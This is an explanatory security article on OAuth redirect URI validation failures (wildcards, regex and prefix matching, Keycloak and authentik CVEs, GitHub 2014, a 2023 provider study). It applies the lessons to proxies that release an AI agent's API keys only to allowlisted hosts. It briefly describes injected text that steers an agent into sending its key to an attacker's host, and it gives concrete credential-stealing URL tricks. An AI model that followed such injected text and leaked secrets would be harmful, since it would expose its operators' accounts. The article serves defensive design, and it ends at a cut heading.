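# OAuth redirect URI validation failures and what they teach about binding an AI agent's secrets to permitted destinations

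## How OAuth delivers a credential to an address, and why the address is checked

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access to data at another online service without giving the application a password. The service issues a credential and sends it to the application through the person's browser. The request that starts the login includes the web address that should receive the credential, called the redirect URI. Because anyone can write such a request, the service has to compare this address with those the application's developer registered in advance. For more than a decade, loose comparisons have let attackers collect other people's credentials. People who run AI agents now depend on a similar comparison in proxies that hold an agent's API keys and release them only to certain hosts.

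### The problem OAuth solves

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data from another service typically asked for the user's password to that service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and had access to everything in the account with no time limit. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also cut off all the others. A break-in at any of them exposed the password and all the data it protected.

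Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, the user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, a string that gives access to the photos within a set scope and for a set time. The printing service is the *client*, the server that logs the user in and issues the token is the *authorization server*, and the server that stores the photos is the *resource server*. One company often runs both servers, and *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally* (Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination an identity provider.

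An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means anyone who holds it can use it as the client could. Nothing in the token ties it to the printing service, so it still works if it is sent somewhere else.

### One login, step by step

The most common OAuth login on the web is the authorization code flow. The example here follows the form in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version of the standard. The client is `print.example` and the authorization server is `login.photos.example`. The hosts and values are invented and shortened.

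Before any user arrives, the printing service's developer registers the client with the authorization server, usually through a web form, and records the redirect URI `https://print.example/callback`. The authorization server assigns the client a public identifier, `print-shop`. Some clients also get a client secret, which works as a password for the application. OAuth calls a client confidential if it can keep its secret private, as a client running on its own web server can. Phone apps and scripts in web pages are usually public clients, which have no secret, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract it.

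**Authorization request.** The user clicks a button to print some photos. The client redirects the browser to the authorization server with this request (the line breaks are only for reading):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=print-shop
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fprint.example%2Fcallback
    &state=k7Qz
    &code_challenge=Hc81v
    &code_challenge_method=S256
Host: login.photos.example
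```

The client makes up `state` and `code_challenge` afresh for each login.

**Login and consent.** The authorization server looks up `print-shop` and compares the redirect URI in the request with the registered one. If they differ, the server must not send the browser to the unregistered address, and it should tell the user about the error. If they match, it logs the user in without sharing the password with the printing service, and asks whether the service may see the photos.

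**Redirect with the code.** After the user agrees, the authorization server answers the browser with a redirect:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://print.example/callback?code=SpL4x&state=k7Qz
```

The browser follows the redirect, which delivers the authorization code to the client. The code alone does not grant access to anything. It can be used only once, and Hardt and colleagues recommend that it expire within ten minutes.

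**Exchange.** The client now contacts the authorization server directly, without the browser:

```
POST /token
Host: login.photos.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=SpL4x
&client_id=print-shop
&client_secret=9fWm2
&code_verifier=tB6yR
```

The authorization server checks that it issued this code to this client, checks the secret and the verifier, and returns an access token, which might last an hour. The extra step lets the access token travel directly from server to server, so it never appears in the browser.

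In a legitimate login, the authorization server creates the code, the token, the client identifier and the client secret. The developer sets the redirect URI, and the client creates the other values. But every value in the authorization request is in a link that the browser opens, and nothing in the link shows who wrote it.

### An attacker can write the request

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) tells implementers to assume that an attacker can get a user's browser to open any address at any time, for instance through a malicious advertisement or a legitimate-looking email. Innocenti and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who has the rights of an ordinary user and can persuade a victim to click a link. This attacker has not broken into any server and cannot read anyone else's network traffic.

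Suppose that the authorization server does not check the redirect URI at all. The attacker copies the public client identifier and writes this:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=print-shop
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fattacker.example%2Fcb
    &state=anything
Host: login.photos.example
```

The victim clicks the link and reaches the real login page, and the consent screen names the real printing service. Once the victim agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to `https://attacker.example/cb?code=SpL4x`, and the attacker reads the code from the log of the web server at that address. The victim might notice the strange redirect URI if the page displays it. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that if the authorization server approves repeat logins automatically, the victim sees no screen at all. Encryption does not prevent this attack, because the connection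 to `attacker.example` can be encrypted too.

The forged link's redirect URI is not the one the developer registered, and the server can check for this difference. The standards took years to settle how closely the two URIs must match.

### What a stolen code is worth

If a public client has no further protection, an attacker who steals its authorization code can send the code and the client's public identifier to the authorization server and get an access token back. This fails for a confidential client, because the exchange also needs the client secret.

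But the attacker can get around the secret by having the real client do the exchange, an attack Lodderstedt and colleagues call authorization code injection. The attacker starts an ordinary login at the printing service on their own computer. When the authorization server's response comes back through the attacker's browser, the attacker replaces the fresh code in it with the stolen one. The printing service redeems the stolen code using its own secret, and the attacker's session there shows the victim's photos.

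OAuth 2.0 includes a check that should catch this. The client repeats the redirect URI during the exchange, and the authorization server compares it with the one in the original request. Here the exchange would fail, because the printing service would send its own callback address and the stolen code came from a request that named `attacker.example`. But according to Lodderstedt and colleagues, providers very often skip the comparison. Others compare the repeated address only with whatever the client registered, so the printing service's address always passes. The 2026 draft by Hardt and colleagues omits the repeated address from its list of parameters for the exchange and requires nearly every client to use PKCE.

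PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange, pronounced "pixy") ties a code to the party that started the login. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, designed it for phones. An app there can receive its redirect at a custom address scheme, an address that opens an app instead of a web page, and a malicious app could register the same scheme and receive the code in the real app's place. Such thefts had already happened when they wrote. Their remedy has the client invent a long random string for each login, the code verifier, and send only a hash of it in the authorization request:

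$$\text{code\_challenge} = \text{BASE64URL}(\text{SHA256}(\text{code\_verifier}))$$

The authorization server stores the challenge with the code. At the exchange, the client sends the verifier, and the server hashes it and compares the result with the stored challenge. SHA-256 is a one-way function, so a thief who has seen the code and the challenge cannot work out the verifier. PKCE also stops ordinary code injection, because the printing service sends the verifier from the attacker's login, which does not match the challenge stored with the victim's code.

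PKCE's protection depends on the client having written the authorization request. The challenge is a value in the link, so an attacker who forges the link can choose the challenge. Against a public client, the attacker can pick a verifier, put its hash in the forged link, and later redeem the stolen code with that verifier. Attacking a confidential client takes more work. The attacker first opens a login at the client in their own browser, copies its challenge into the victim's link, and then injects the stolen code into that same login, for which the client holds the matching verifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this attack complex, and it does require close coordination with the victim's session. They still conclude from it that PKCE does not remove the need to keep codes from reaching attackers.

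The `state` value protects against an attacker who plants a credential instead of stealing one. The attacker gets the victim's browser to open the printing service's callback address with a code from the attacker's own account, and the victim then unknowingly works inside that account. The client prevents this by tying a random `state` to the browser session that began the login and rejecting any response with a different value. This check doesn't stop an attack that uses a forged redirect URI, because the response goes to `attacker.example` and the client never receives it.

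One older flow lacks even the protection of the exchange. In the implicit grant the request says `response_type=token`, and the authorization server puts the access token itself into the redirect:

```
Location: https://print.example/callback#access_token=2Yot9
```

Browsers do not send the fragment, the part after the `#`, to the web server, but a script on the page that loads can read it. Hardt included this flow for applications that run entirely in the browser because it saves a round trip, but warned that other programs with access to the browser might read the token. The authorization server never authenticates the client in this flow, so who gets the token depends mainly on the redirect URI. Lodderstedt and colleagues now advise against the implicit grant unless the client has dealt with the ways a token can leak, and the 2026 draft drops it. Many of the attacks on loose matching are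 worst where the implicit grant is in use.

The table sets out which thefts each protection stops, assuming that the authorization server does not carry out the repeated-address check.

| Theft | Client secret | PKCE |
|---|---|---|
| Code leaks from a login that the client started; attacker redeems it directly | Stops it | Stops it |
| Code leaks from a login that the client started; attacker injects it into a session at the client | No help, because the client adds the secret | Stops it |
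| Code comes from a request that the attacker wrote; attacker redeems it directly | Stops it | No help, because the attacker chose the challenge |
| Code comes from a request that the attacker wrote; attacker injects it into a session at the client | No help, because the client adds the secret | Stops it, unless the attacker copied the challenge from that session |
| Access token arrives at the attacker's address through the implicit grant | No help | No help |

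### The same decision in front of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, and many of those actions are requests to online services that demand an API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies the account. An agent that holds the key can leak it. It reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and text in one of them may steer it into sending the key somewhere it should not go. A secret proxy takes the key out of the agent's reach. The agent holds a placeholder, a stand-in string that is worthless anywhere else, and writes its requests as if the placeholder were the key:

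```
GET /v1/invoices
Host: api.billing.example
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER-1
```

The proxy checks the destination of each outgoing request against a host allowlist, the list of hosts to which this key may be sent. If the request is addressed to `api.billing.example` and that host is on the list, the proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request. If the agent has addressed the request to `attacker.example`, which is not on the list, the proxy must withhold the key, whatever else it does with the request. This protects the key but does not make the agent's actions safe, because the agent can still misuse the billing service through the proxy. How well it protects the key depends on how the proxy compares the requested host with the list.

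In both OAuth and the agent's proxy, a trusted party holds a secret, a less trusted party names the destination, and a rule determines whether the secret is sent there. In OAuth, the authorization server holds the secret and whoever wrote the link names the destination. In the other system, the proxy holds the secret and the agent names the destination, but if the agent is following instructions in text it has just read, the stranger who wrote that text may be choosing the destination.

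Another OAuth case is closer to the proxy's than the redirect is. Some clients work with any server that offers a standard interface, such as one for email or calendars, and a user or administrator enters the server's address only during setup. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how an attacker can run a counterfeit resource server and trick such a client into sending it an access token that is valid elsewhere. The client attaches the token to a request and sends it to the wrong address, which it received at runtime, without using a browser redirect.

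## Wildcards and regular expressions in the permitted host

The simplest way for an authorization server to check the redirect URI in a request is to compare it with the registered one, character for character. Many servers also let a developer register a pattern and accept any address that matches it. A pattern usually contains a wildcard (`*`), which stands for text that can vary. A wildcard in the path should at least keep the credential on the developer's own host, but a mistake with a wildcard in the host name can send the credential to a stranger's machine.

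### Why developers register patterns

Many software teams publish each proposed change to a website at its own temporary address, called a preview deployment, so that colleagues can try it before release. The printing service might have previews at `https://change-418.preview.print.example` and `https://change-419.preview.print.example`, and testers need to log in at both. If the authorization server compares addresses exactly, someone has to register every new preview before its login works.

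Lyck (2021), in *Valid Redirect URIs for dynamic URLs*, raised this problem on the user mailing list of Keycloak, an open-source authorization server. Thomas Darimont replied that Keycloak restricts wildcards on purpose because the OAuth standard recommends explicit addresses, but he agreed that changing subdomains are a common requirement. He suggested three workarounds. Lyck could register `https://*`, which accepts every HTTPS address, though Darimont did not recommend it. A script could add each new address through Keycloak's administration interface. Or Lyck could change Keycloak's checking code, taking care to allow the wildcard only in the subdomain. The script keeps the comparison exact, but the team has to maintain it and give it permission to edit the registration.

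A service that gives every customer a subdomain, such as `https://acme.print.example`, has the same difficulty. With a thousand customers, the developer would have to keep a thousand registered addresses up to date. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that some clients want to carry transaction information in extra parameters of the redirect URI, which a fixed address cannot hold. They also report that patterns proved harder to implement and manage than exact matching, and that attackers have exploited both faulty matching code and badly written patterns.

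Three things can go wrong with a host pattern. The server can apply it incorrectly, it can match addresses that its author didn't mean to allow, or an attacker can gain control of an address that the author did mean to allow.

### A matcher that misreads the pattern or the address

In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a developer registers this pattern:

```
https://*.somesite.example/*
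```

The developer wants to allow any subdomain of `somesite.example`, for instance `https://app1.somesite.example/redirect`. But a naive matcher lets `*` stand for any characters at all, including those that cannot occur in a host name. An attacker who owns `attacker.example` can then ask for a redirect to this address:

```
https://attacker.example/.somesite.example/
```

The matcher works through the two texts from left to right:

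| Part of the pattern | Text it matches in the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| `https://` | `https://` |
| `*` | `attacker.example/` |
| `.somesite.example` | `.somesite.example` |
| `/` | `/` |
| `*` | nothing, which a wildcard allows |

The whole address matches the pattern, so the server accepts it. Lodderstedt and colleagues print the attacker's address without the final slash. That version matches only if the matcher treats the pattern's `/*` ending as optional, but the attacker can add the slash.

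A browser, however, takes the host in the same address to be the text between `//` and the next slash, question mark or `#`, which here is `attacker.example`. The rest, `/.somesite.example/`, is a path on the attacker's server, where the attacker can create any path. The attack works because the first `*` matches the slash that ends the host name. It also works with a question mark, as in `https://attacker.example?.somesite.example/`.

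The matcher can avoid this by limiting the first `*` to characters that are valid in a domain name. It can also split the address into its parts and compare only the host with the pattern's host. That works only if the matcher splits the address exactly as the browser will, and Keycloak's developers have had repeated trouble with this.

#### Keycloak and the text before the @

A web address can include user-info, which is a user name and password placed before the host and followed by an `@`, as in `https://maria:secret@example.com/`. Few sites use it today. An address can also contain percent-encoded characters, such as `%2e` for a dot and `%2f` for a slash. A browser does not treat an encoded slash as the end of the host.

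The flaw CVE-2023-6291 combined the two features. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.) Keshri (2023), in *CVE-2023-6291 keycloak*, gives this example of an address that Keycloak misread:

```
https://www%2ekeycloak%2eorg%2fapp%2f:y@example.com
```

A browser finds no real slash after `https://`, so it treats everything that follows as one block. It takes the text before the `@` as a user name and the password `y`, and connects to `example.com`.

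Keycloak decoded the address before checking it, which produced this:

```
https://www.keycloak.org/app/:y@example.com
```

After decoding, a real slash follows `www.keycloak.org`, so that appears to be the host and `example.com` part of the path. If a client had registered `https://www.keycloak.org/app/*`, the decoded address would pass because it begins with the registered text, but the browser would take the credential to `example.com`. OSV's *GHSA-mpwq-j3xf-7m5w* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, explains that the decoded text no longer represented the original input.

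Keycloak 23.0.3 fixed the flaw in December 2023, as did version 22.0.7 of Red Hat's supported build. The security company Miggo published a machine-written analysis of the patch, so its details need some caution. According to that analysis, the old code removed only the query (the part after the question mark) before the wildcard comparison, and the patched code also removes the user-info and the fragment.

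Red Hat's *CVE-2024-2419* describes another bypass of the permitted hosts as very similar to the one from 2023. It affected Keycloak and Red Hat's build of it, but not Red Hat Single Sign-On, a related product that runs on different underlying software. Red Hat says Single Sign-On was unaffected because that software parsed the address correctly. The safety of the check therefore depended on a component written by someone else.

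According to a reply in *How to handle redirect_uri with exact string matching in 24.0.3?* (2024), Keycloak stopped applying wildcards to redirect URIs that contain user-info from version 24.0.3, and required an exact match instead. This rule works only if Keycloak detects the user-info. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7504* describes how an attacker could prevent that by putting several `@` characters in the address. Java's address parser, which Keycloak uses, then failed to extract any user-info and left that part of the address undivided. Keycloak therefore treated the address as having no user-info, fell back to the wildcard comparison, and accepted it. Red Hat opened its record of this flaw in April 2026, more than two years after the first fix.

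For the 2026 flaw, Red Hat advises listing every permitted address instead of using wildcards. Comparing the original text exactly does not require finding the host. If the address in the request is identical to the registered one, a browser will treat both the same way, however it parses them.

#### A patch that missed one response mode

Keycloak's developers repaired a second wildcard flaw, CVE-2023-6134, in December 2023, but the repair was incomplete. Some address schemes (the part before the first colon, such as `https`) can make a browser run the rest of the address as a script. Before the repair, Keycloak rejected certain schemes in redirect URIs but accepted them if the attacker appended a wildcard. OSV's *CVE-2023-6134* (2023) attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix for another flaw from 2020.

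Red Hat released its patch on 14 December. Four days later, Cascella (2023), in *CVE-2023-6927 keycloak*, recorded a way around it that Pontus Hanssen had reported. An authorization request can include a `response_mode` parameter, which controls how the server returns its answer. With the value `form_post`, the server sends the browser a form containing the code, and the browser submits it to the redirect URI. `form_post.jwt` does the same but packs the answer into a signed token. The patch stopped the original attack, which used `form_post`, but an attacker who switched to `form_post.jwt` could still steal codes or tokens from clients that had registered a wildcard.

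Keycloak 23.0.4 closed this gap. The earlier patch had evidently protected one way of returning the response but not another, although both deliver the credential to the same redirect URI. An attacker can choose between them because `response_mode` is set in the link. To cover every response mode, a check has to run before the server acts on that parameter.

According to Cascella's record, this bypass gets around the patch for CVE-2023-6134, not the user-info fix. The two are easy to confuse because Red Hat's *RHSA-2023:7860*, the notice for version 22.0.7, swaps the descriptions of CVE-2023-6291 and CVE-2023-6134.

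### A pattern that permits more than its author meant

A matcher can also apply a pattern correctly and still accept an attacker's address if the pattern is too broad. authentik, another open-source authorization server, had this problem because it compared redirect URIs as regular expressions, where a dot matches any single character. To match only a literal dot, the pattern needs a backslash before it, as in `\.`.

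authentik's *CVE-2024-52289* describes what happened when an administrator left the list of permitted addresses empty. authentik saved the first redirect URI it received and used it as the permitted one, but did not escape the dots. The documentation did not take the special characters into account either, so an administrator who typed in an ordinary address could easily create the same weakness. In the advisory's example, the saved address is `https://foo.example.com` and the attacker registers the domain `fooaexample.com`:

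```
saved expression:   https://foo.example.com
attacker's address: https://fooaexample.com
```

The attacker's address differs from the saved expression only in having an `a` where the expression has a dot. The address passes because the dot matches any character. But only whoever controls `example.com` can create `foo.example.com`, while `fooaexample.com` is a separate domain that anyone can register if it is available.

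The other dot does not help the attacker, because replacing it would give a name such as `foo.exampleacom`, and no top-level domain `exampleacom` exists. The trick would not work against a saved address of `https://example.com` for the same reason, so an administrator who tested it there could wrongly conclude that the comparison was sound.

Saving the first address also created a risk that if the first request came from an attacker's link, authentik would save the attacker's address as the permitted one. The advisory focuses on the separate problem of escaping dots.

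Hanssen reported this flaw too. authentik fixed it in versions 2024.8.5 and 2024.10.3, and MITRE's *authentik has an insecure default configuration for OAuth2 Redirect URIs* (2024) classifies it as an incorrect regular expression. The new versions add a setting to each redirect URI that determines whether authentik compares it strictly or as a regular expression. The upgrade sets every existing address to strict, so some logins may fail until administrators who rely on regular expressions switch them back on by hand. Leaving every address as a regular expression would have avoided these failures but kept the flaw wherever nobody had escaped the dots.

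#### Expressions without a fixed beginning or end

Even with its dots escaped, an expression can accept an attacker's address if it only has to match part of the address. Many programming languages have a search function that looks for a match anywhere in a text, and some have another that requires a match at the beginning but ignores whatever follows. Adding anchors, `^` for the beginning and `$` for the end, requires the expression to match the whole address, as does using a function that always compares the full text. The table shows what an attacker can get accepted in each case.

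| Expression | How the server applies it | Attacker's address that passes |
|---|---|---|
| `https://foo.example.com` | To the whole address | `https://fooaexample.com` |
| `https://foo\.example\.com` | Anywhere in the address | `https://attacker.example/?x=https://foo.example.com` |
| `https://foo\.example\.com` | From the beginning only | `https://foo.example.com.attacker.example` |
| `https://foo\.example\.com` | To the whole address | None |

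The address in the third row works because control over a domain name runs from right to left. The owner of `attacker.example` can create any name that ends in `.attacker.example`, including one that begins with someone else's domain. An expression that checks only the beginning of a host name therefore checks only the part that an attacker can choose.

Keycloak's wildcards had this fault for years, even though they are not regular expressions. Keycloak's upgrading guide explains that versions before 26.6.3 accepted patterns such as `https://example.com*`. An administrator who registers this probably wants to allow every page on `example.com`. But no slash ends the host name, so the pattern also matched `https://example.com.other.domain.com`, which belongs to the owner of `domain.com`. Since version 26.6.3, Keycloak treats such a pattern as `https://example.com/*`.

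Darimont had advised against the pattern `https://*`, but Keycloak still accepts it on the grounds that nobody can misunderstand it. That distinction is reasonable if the aim is to prevent accidents. But the pattern gives a client that uses it no protection, because it matches any HTTPS site, including an attacker's.

An overly narrow pattern makes a legitimate login fail, and someone complains. An overly broad one is hard to notice in normal use because every legitimate login succeeds, as do tests with the developer's own addresses. The fault shows up only when someone deliberately tries an address that the server should reject.

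### A correct pattern and a name under someone else's control

A server may read `https://*.somesite.example/*` as the developer intended and accept only hosts under `somesite.example`. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that the client is still open to attack if somebody else can get a host under that domain. Their example is a subdomain takeover, which starts with an abandoned entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates host names into network addresses.

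A DNS record of the type CNAME makes one name an alias of another. Say the company behind `somesite.example` once hired an outside provider for a help page and created this record:

```
external-service.somesite.example  CNAME  customer-abc.service.example
```

The company later cancels its account. The provider removes `customer-abc.service.example`, but nobody deletes the DNS record, so the company's subdomain still points to that name. An attacker then opens an account with the provider and picks the customer name `customer-abc`. The name exists again, and browsers that visit `external-service.somesite.example` now reach the attacker's pages. The attacker has not broken into the company's servers or changed its DNS records.

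The attacker then writes an authorization request with the redirect URI `https://external-service.somesite.example/cb`. The matcher correctly accepts the host as a subdomain of `somesite.example`, and the attacker receives the code. Requiring `https` is unlikely to help, because certificate authorities commonly issue a certificate for a hostname to anyone who can show control of the web server at that hostname.

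Improving the matcher or the pattern's syntax cannot prevent this, because both deal with the text of the name, which has not changed since the company ran the help page. The company has to delete DNS records when it gives up a service, including records that nobody connects with logins. A wildcard makes this harder because it makes every forgotten subdomain a permitted destination for credentials.

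If the client had registered only `https://app1.somesite.example/redirect`, the attacker would gain nothing from the old help page. But if `app1` itself were the abandoned name, the exact address would still match and the attacker would receive the code. With exact registration, the company would only have to watch the names it registered, instead of every name under its domain.

The setups that lead teams to use wildcards can also give outsiders control of a matching host. If a service gives each customer a subdomain and lets customers put their own scripts on their pages, an attacker can sign up and collect other people's credentials there, without needing an abandoned DNS record. Preview deployments carry a similar risk when they run on a hosting company's shared domain, because a pattern such as `https://*.hosting.example/*` would also match the previews of every other customer. Even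 on the team's own domain, a preview may run code that nobody has reviewed yet.

The government of British Columbia's shared login service forbids wildcards in the domain and subdomain of a redirect URI. It allows them in the path but advises against them for live systems. Forbidding wildcards in the host keeps a takeover of an unrelated subdomain from exposing a credential, but the service still relies on the path check when several parties share a host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3872* describes a Keycloak flaw that let an attacker who controlled another path on the same web server bypass the path restriction in a wildcard redirect URI and steal an access token.

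## Path prefixes at GitHub in 2014 and at sixteen providers in 2023

A host usually serves many pages, but a client builds only one or a few of them to receive authorization codes. Some authorization servers accept any redirect URI that begins with the registered one. This rule, called prefix matching, saves developers from registering every page where a login might end, but it also lets whoever writes the authorization request choose which matching page receives the code.

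GitHub is the authorization server for sites that let people log in with a GitHub account. *How I hacked Github again* (Homakov, 2014) quotes GitHub's documented rule at the time, which required the host and port to match the registered address exactly and the path to be a subdirectory of the registered path. Under this rule, a printing service that registered `https://print.example/callback` could also receive codes at `https://print.example/callback/europe`. According to Yibelo (2016), Facebook had a similar rule that accepted the registered directory and anything that followed it.

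### How Homakov reached private repositories

Homakov, a security consultant, tested this rule a few days after GitHub began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws. In a web address, the path segment `..` means "go up one level", and a browser works out these steps before it requests the page. A check that only compares the beginning of the text does not take them into account:

```
registered:             https://print.example/callback
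requested:              https://print.example/callback/../gallery/maria
opened by the browser:  https://print.example/gallery/maria
```

The requested address begins with the registered one, so it passes. The browser then leaves the `callback` directory and opens a gallery page, with the code attached. Security researchers call this path traversal, and GitHub's check allowed it. Yibelo describes a variant at Moves. The Moves authorization server accepted an address that started in an unregistered directory and used dots and repeated slashes to lead back to the registered one, but the browser ended up in the unregistered directory.

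The attacker still has to read the code from the page where it arrives. Homakov chose Gist, GitHub's service for publishing snippets of text and code, where any user can create a page. GitHub had also pre-approved Gist as a client, so a logged-in victim who opened the forged link reached Homakov's page without seeing a consent screen.

Homakov's page contained an image stored on another server. When a browser fetches such an image, it can send the page's address in the `Referer` header. GitHub normally prevented this by rewriting image addresses to go through its own proxy, which did not forward the header. He put an extra slash at the start of the image address. GitHub's Ruby library parsed the result as a path on GitHub's own site, but Chrome and Firefox parsed it as an address on another host. The browser therefore fetched the image directly from the attacker's server and sent the page's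 address, including the code.

GitHub should still have stopped the attack when Gist exchanged the code for a token, because Gist would send its normal callback address instead of the altered one. But Homakov found that GitHub issued an access token whatever address the client sent. An attacker could therefore open Gist's real callback with the stolen code and be logged in as the victim. Homakov notes that the path flaw and the missing address check were of little use on their own. He had earlier found the same missing check at VK, a Russian social network.

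Two more flaws extended the attack beyond Gist. Gist kept the access token in a cookie that anyone with the session could decode, so an attacker could use the token elsewhere. GitHub also approved whatever permissions Gist requested, including read and write access to private repositories, and the attacker could add those permissions to the forged link. The attack needed one click and no script. GitHub paid Homakov $4,000.

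### What GitHub repaired

The table compares the flaws in Homakov's account with the remedies in GitHub's public notes on its bounty program.

| Flaw | What the attacker gained | Remedy that GitHub recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Path check ignored `..` | Choice of the page that received the code | Better checking of redirect addresses |
| No address comparison at the exchange | Use of the stolen code at Gist | None |
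| Image address escaped rewriting | The code itself | Stricter rewriting, and no `Referer` from links in any gist |
| Access token in Gist's cookie | A token that worked outside Gist | Removal from the cookie, and revocation of exposed tokens |
| Automatic approval of any permission | Access to private repositories | Gist limited to public profile information |

GitHub describes the path flaw as previously reported. GitHub's *Open redirect* (2014), dated 6 February, credits the researcher adob with finding several flaws in how GitHub parsed redirect addresses, some of which gave access to other people's accounts at OAuth clients. GitHub's *Gist excessive OAuth scope* (2014), dated the day before, records the new limit on Gist's permissions.

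It is unclear whether GitHub ever added the missing check at the exchange. Homakov writes that GitHub fixed the vulnerabilities promptly. iTnews' *GitHub bugs allow account hijacking* also reported five repaired bugs, but it lists a caching problem instead of the missing check that Homakov lists. GitHub failed the same test in 2023, so it may never have added the check, or a later change may have removed it.

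GitHub also kept the subdirectory rule, which left its clients responsible for every page the rule covered. Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla, let people log in with GitHub. A researcher who signed as Mario reported that he could name an individual bug's page as the redirect URI. If he got the victim to click a link posted on that page, he would receive the code in the `Referer` header. He suggested that Bugzilla suppress the header for links that users post. Mozilla rated a related report by netfuzzerr as high severity and fixed the problem.

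### Sixteen providers under test

Nine years after Homakov's report, Innocenti and colleagues tested how other identity providers check the path. They use "path confusion" to mean adding path elements that two pieces of software interpret differently. Path traversal is one form of it.

The researchers began with the 15,000 most popular websites in a ranking from February 2022. A crawler found 728 with a login page that offered at least one outside provider. The researchers kept the 28 providers that at least three of these sites used. They then removed those that demanded real personal information or two-factor authentication, or that restricted access by country, which left 22. They lost several more because sites blocked automated logins, and completed 464 logins across 378 sites and 16 providers. The 16 do not include Google or Apple, whose login buttons are very common.

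A program drove a browser through each login with a test account, while a proxy altered the redirect URI on its way to the provider. The researchers tried 20 alterations of the path. The simplest added an ordinary subdirectory, and others combined steps up to a parent directory with special characters and one or more layers of percent-encoding. Each alteration included a marker word, and the researchers counted a provider as vulnerable if its final redirect still contained that word.

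Six providers failed. The table also shows the results of two other tests. One added a second `code` parameter to the redirect URI, and the other examined the check at the exchange.

| Providers | Accepted an altered path | Accepted a second code | Caught the altered address at the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, NAVER | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, VK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlassian, Facebook | Yes | No | Yes |
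| LINE, LinkedIn, OK, ORCID, Slack, Yahoo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dropbox, Kakao, Twitter, Yandex | No | No | Yes |

The six path failures may not be equally serious. Innocenti and colleagues give one verdict per provider, and accepting a plain subdirectory was enough to fail. GitHub's documented rule allowed subdirectories, so GitHub would have failed even with a flawless parser. A provider that allows subdirectories but handles `..` correctly limits the attacker to pages below the callback, but a provider that parses the path incorrectly can expose every page on the site. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, had the more serious problem, and the researchers demonstrated it by using encoded parent-directory sequences to leave the callback's directory.

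### A second code in the same address

The attack with a second code leaves the path unchanged. The attacker adds a `code` parameter to the redirect URI, with a made-up value or an unused code from a login of their own. If the provider accepts this address, it appends the victim's real code as usual, and the browser arrives at the correct callback with both:

```
https://print.example/callback?code=OLD77&code=SpL4x&state=k7Qz
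```

This is parameter pollution, which means repeating a parameter so that different programs pick different values. Some web software reads the first value and some reads the last. If the printing service reads the first, it sends `OLD77` to the exchange and ignores the victim's code.

The researchers tested this with their own client, registered with all 16 providers. Ten providers delivered both codes. The test did not measure how many real clients would use the attacker's value, so it does not show how many logins an attacker could exploit.

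### Why the stolen code still works

In a normal login, a code that leaks from the callback page is seldom useful to a thief because the client uses it up almost at once. According to Innocenti and colleagues, this is why researchers have paid little attention to leaked codes.

In both attacks, the attacker doesn't have to race the client to redeem the code. If the code goes to the wrong page, that page normally won't redeem it, because the developer didn't build it to handle logins. A photo gallery, for example, would treat `code` as an unknown parameter. If the code arrives at the right page alongside the attacker's value, the client may redeem the attacker's value instead. The victim's code then stays valid until it expires, which takes ten minutes at GitHub.

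Sending the code to another page also gives the attacker more places to look for a leak. That page could let users insert HTML, belong to another customer of the same site, be an open redirector that forwards the browser elsewhere, or load scripts from other companies. Without path confusion, the attacker would need to find such a weakness on the callback page itself.

In 46 of the 464 logins, on 30 sites, the researchers found that even the callback page leaked codes to outside domains. Of the 76 domains that received codes, 30% belonged to advertising networks, the largest group. Some of these networks auction advertising space while the page loads and send bidders the page's address, which includes the code, so anyone who signs up as an advertiser can receive it. The codes have normally been used by then, but parameter pollution can leave them unused. The researchers report confirming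 on real websites that the attack is practical when the provider also fails to check the redirect URI at the code exchange.

### The check at the exchange

The researchers tested the repeated-address check by using their own client to send an altered redirect URI in the authorization request and the original one in the code exchange. Fourteen providers rejected the exchange, but GitHub and NAVER issued an access token.

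GitHub's documentation at the time listed the redirect URI as optional in the token exchange, and the exchange also succeeded when the researchers left it out. NAVER's documentation did not mention the URI for this exchange, and NAVER did not require it either. The researchers could not see either provider's code, so they could not tell whether GitHub and NAVER compared the URIs badly or not at all.

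Fourteen of the 16 providers passed, which is better than the warning from Lodderstedt and colleagues about this check would suggest. VK, where Homakov had once found the same fault, was among those that passed. All 16 were popular providers, though, and smaller ones may do worse.

A correct comparison can still fail to stop parameter pollution because of how some clients build the redirect URI they repeat in the exchange. A client whose redirect URI has variable parameters may rebuild it from the response it has just received, removing the `code` and `state` it recognizes and keeping everything else. If an attacker has added a second `code`, the client may keep that too, and the URI in the exchange then matches the altered one in the request.

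The researchers simulated such a client with the ten providers that accepted a second code. Six of them, GitHub, NAVER, LinkedIn, OK, Slack and VK, completed the login. LINE, Microsoft, ORCID and Yahoo refused, even though the two addresses were identical and would have passed a plain comparison. The researchers suspect that these four apply their own rules. The refusals stopped the attack in this test, but client developers cannot rely on unpublished rules.

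The complete attack was possible at NAVER. The researchers chose a client site with an open redirector that had been publicly reported in 2018 as a very low risk and apparently never fixed. The altered path sent the code to the redirector, which forwarded it to the attacker's server. The attacker could then inject the code into a login session at the site and, because NAVER did not compare the addresses, gain full control of the account. The researchers used only their own accounts.

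### Was the standard unclear?

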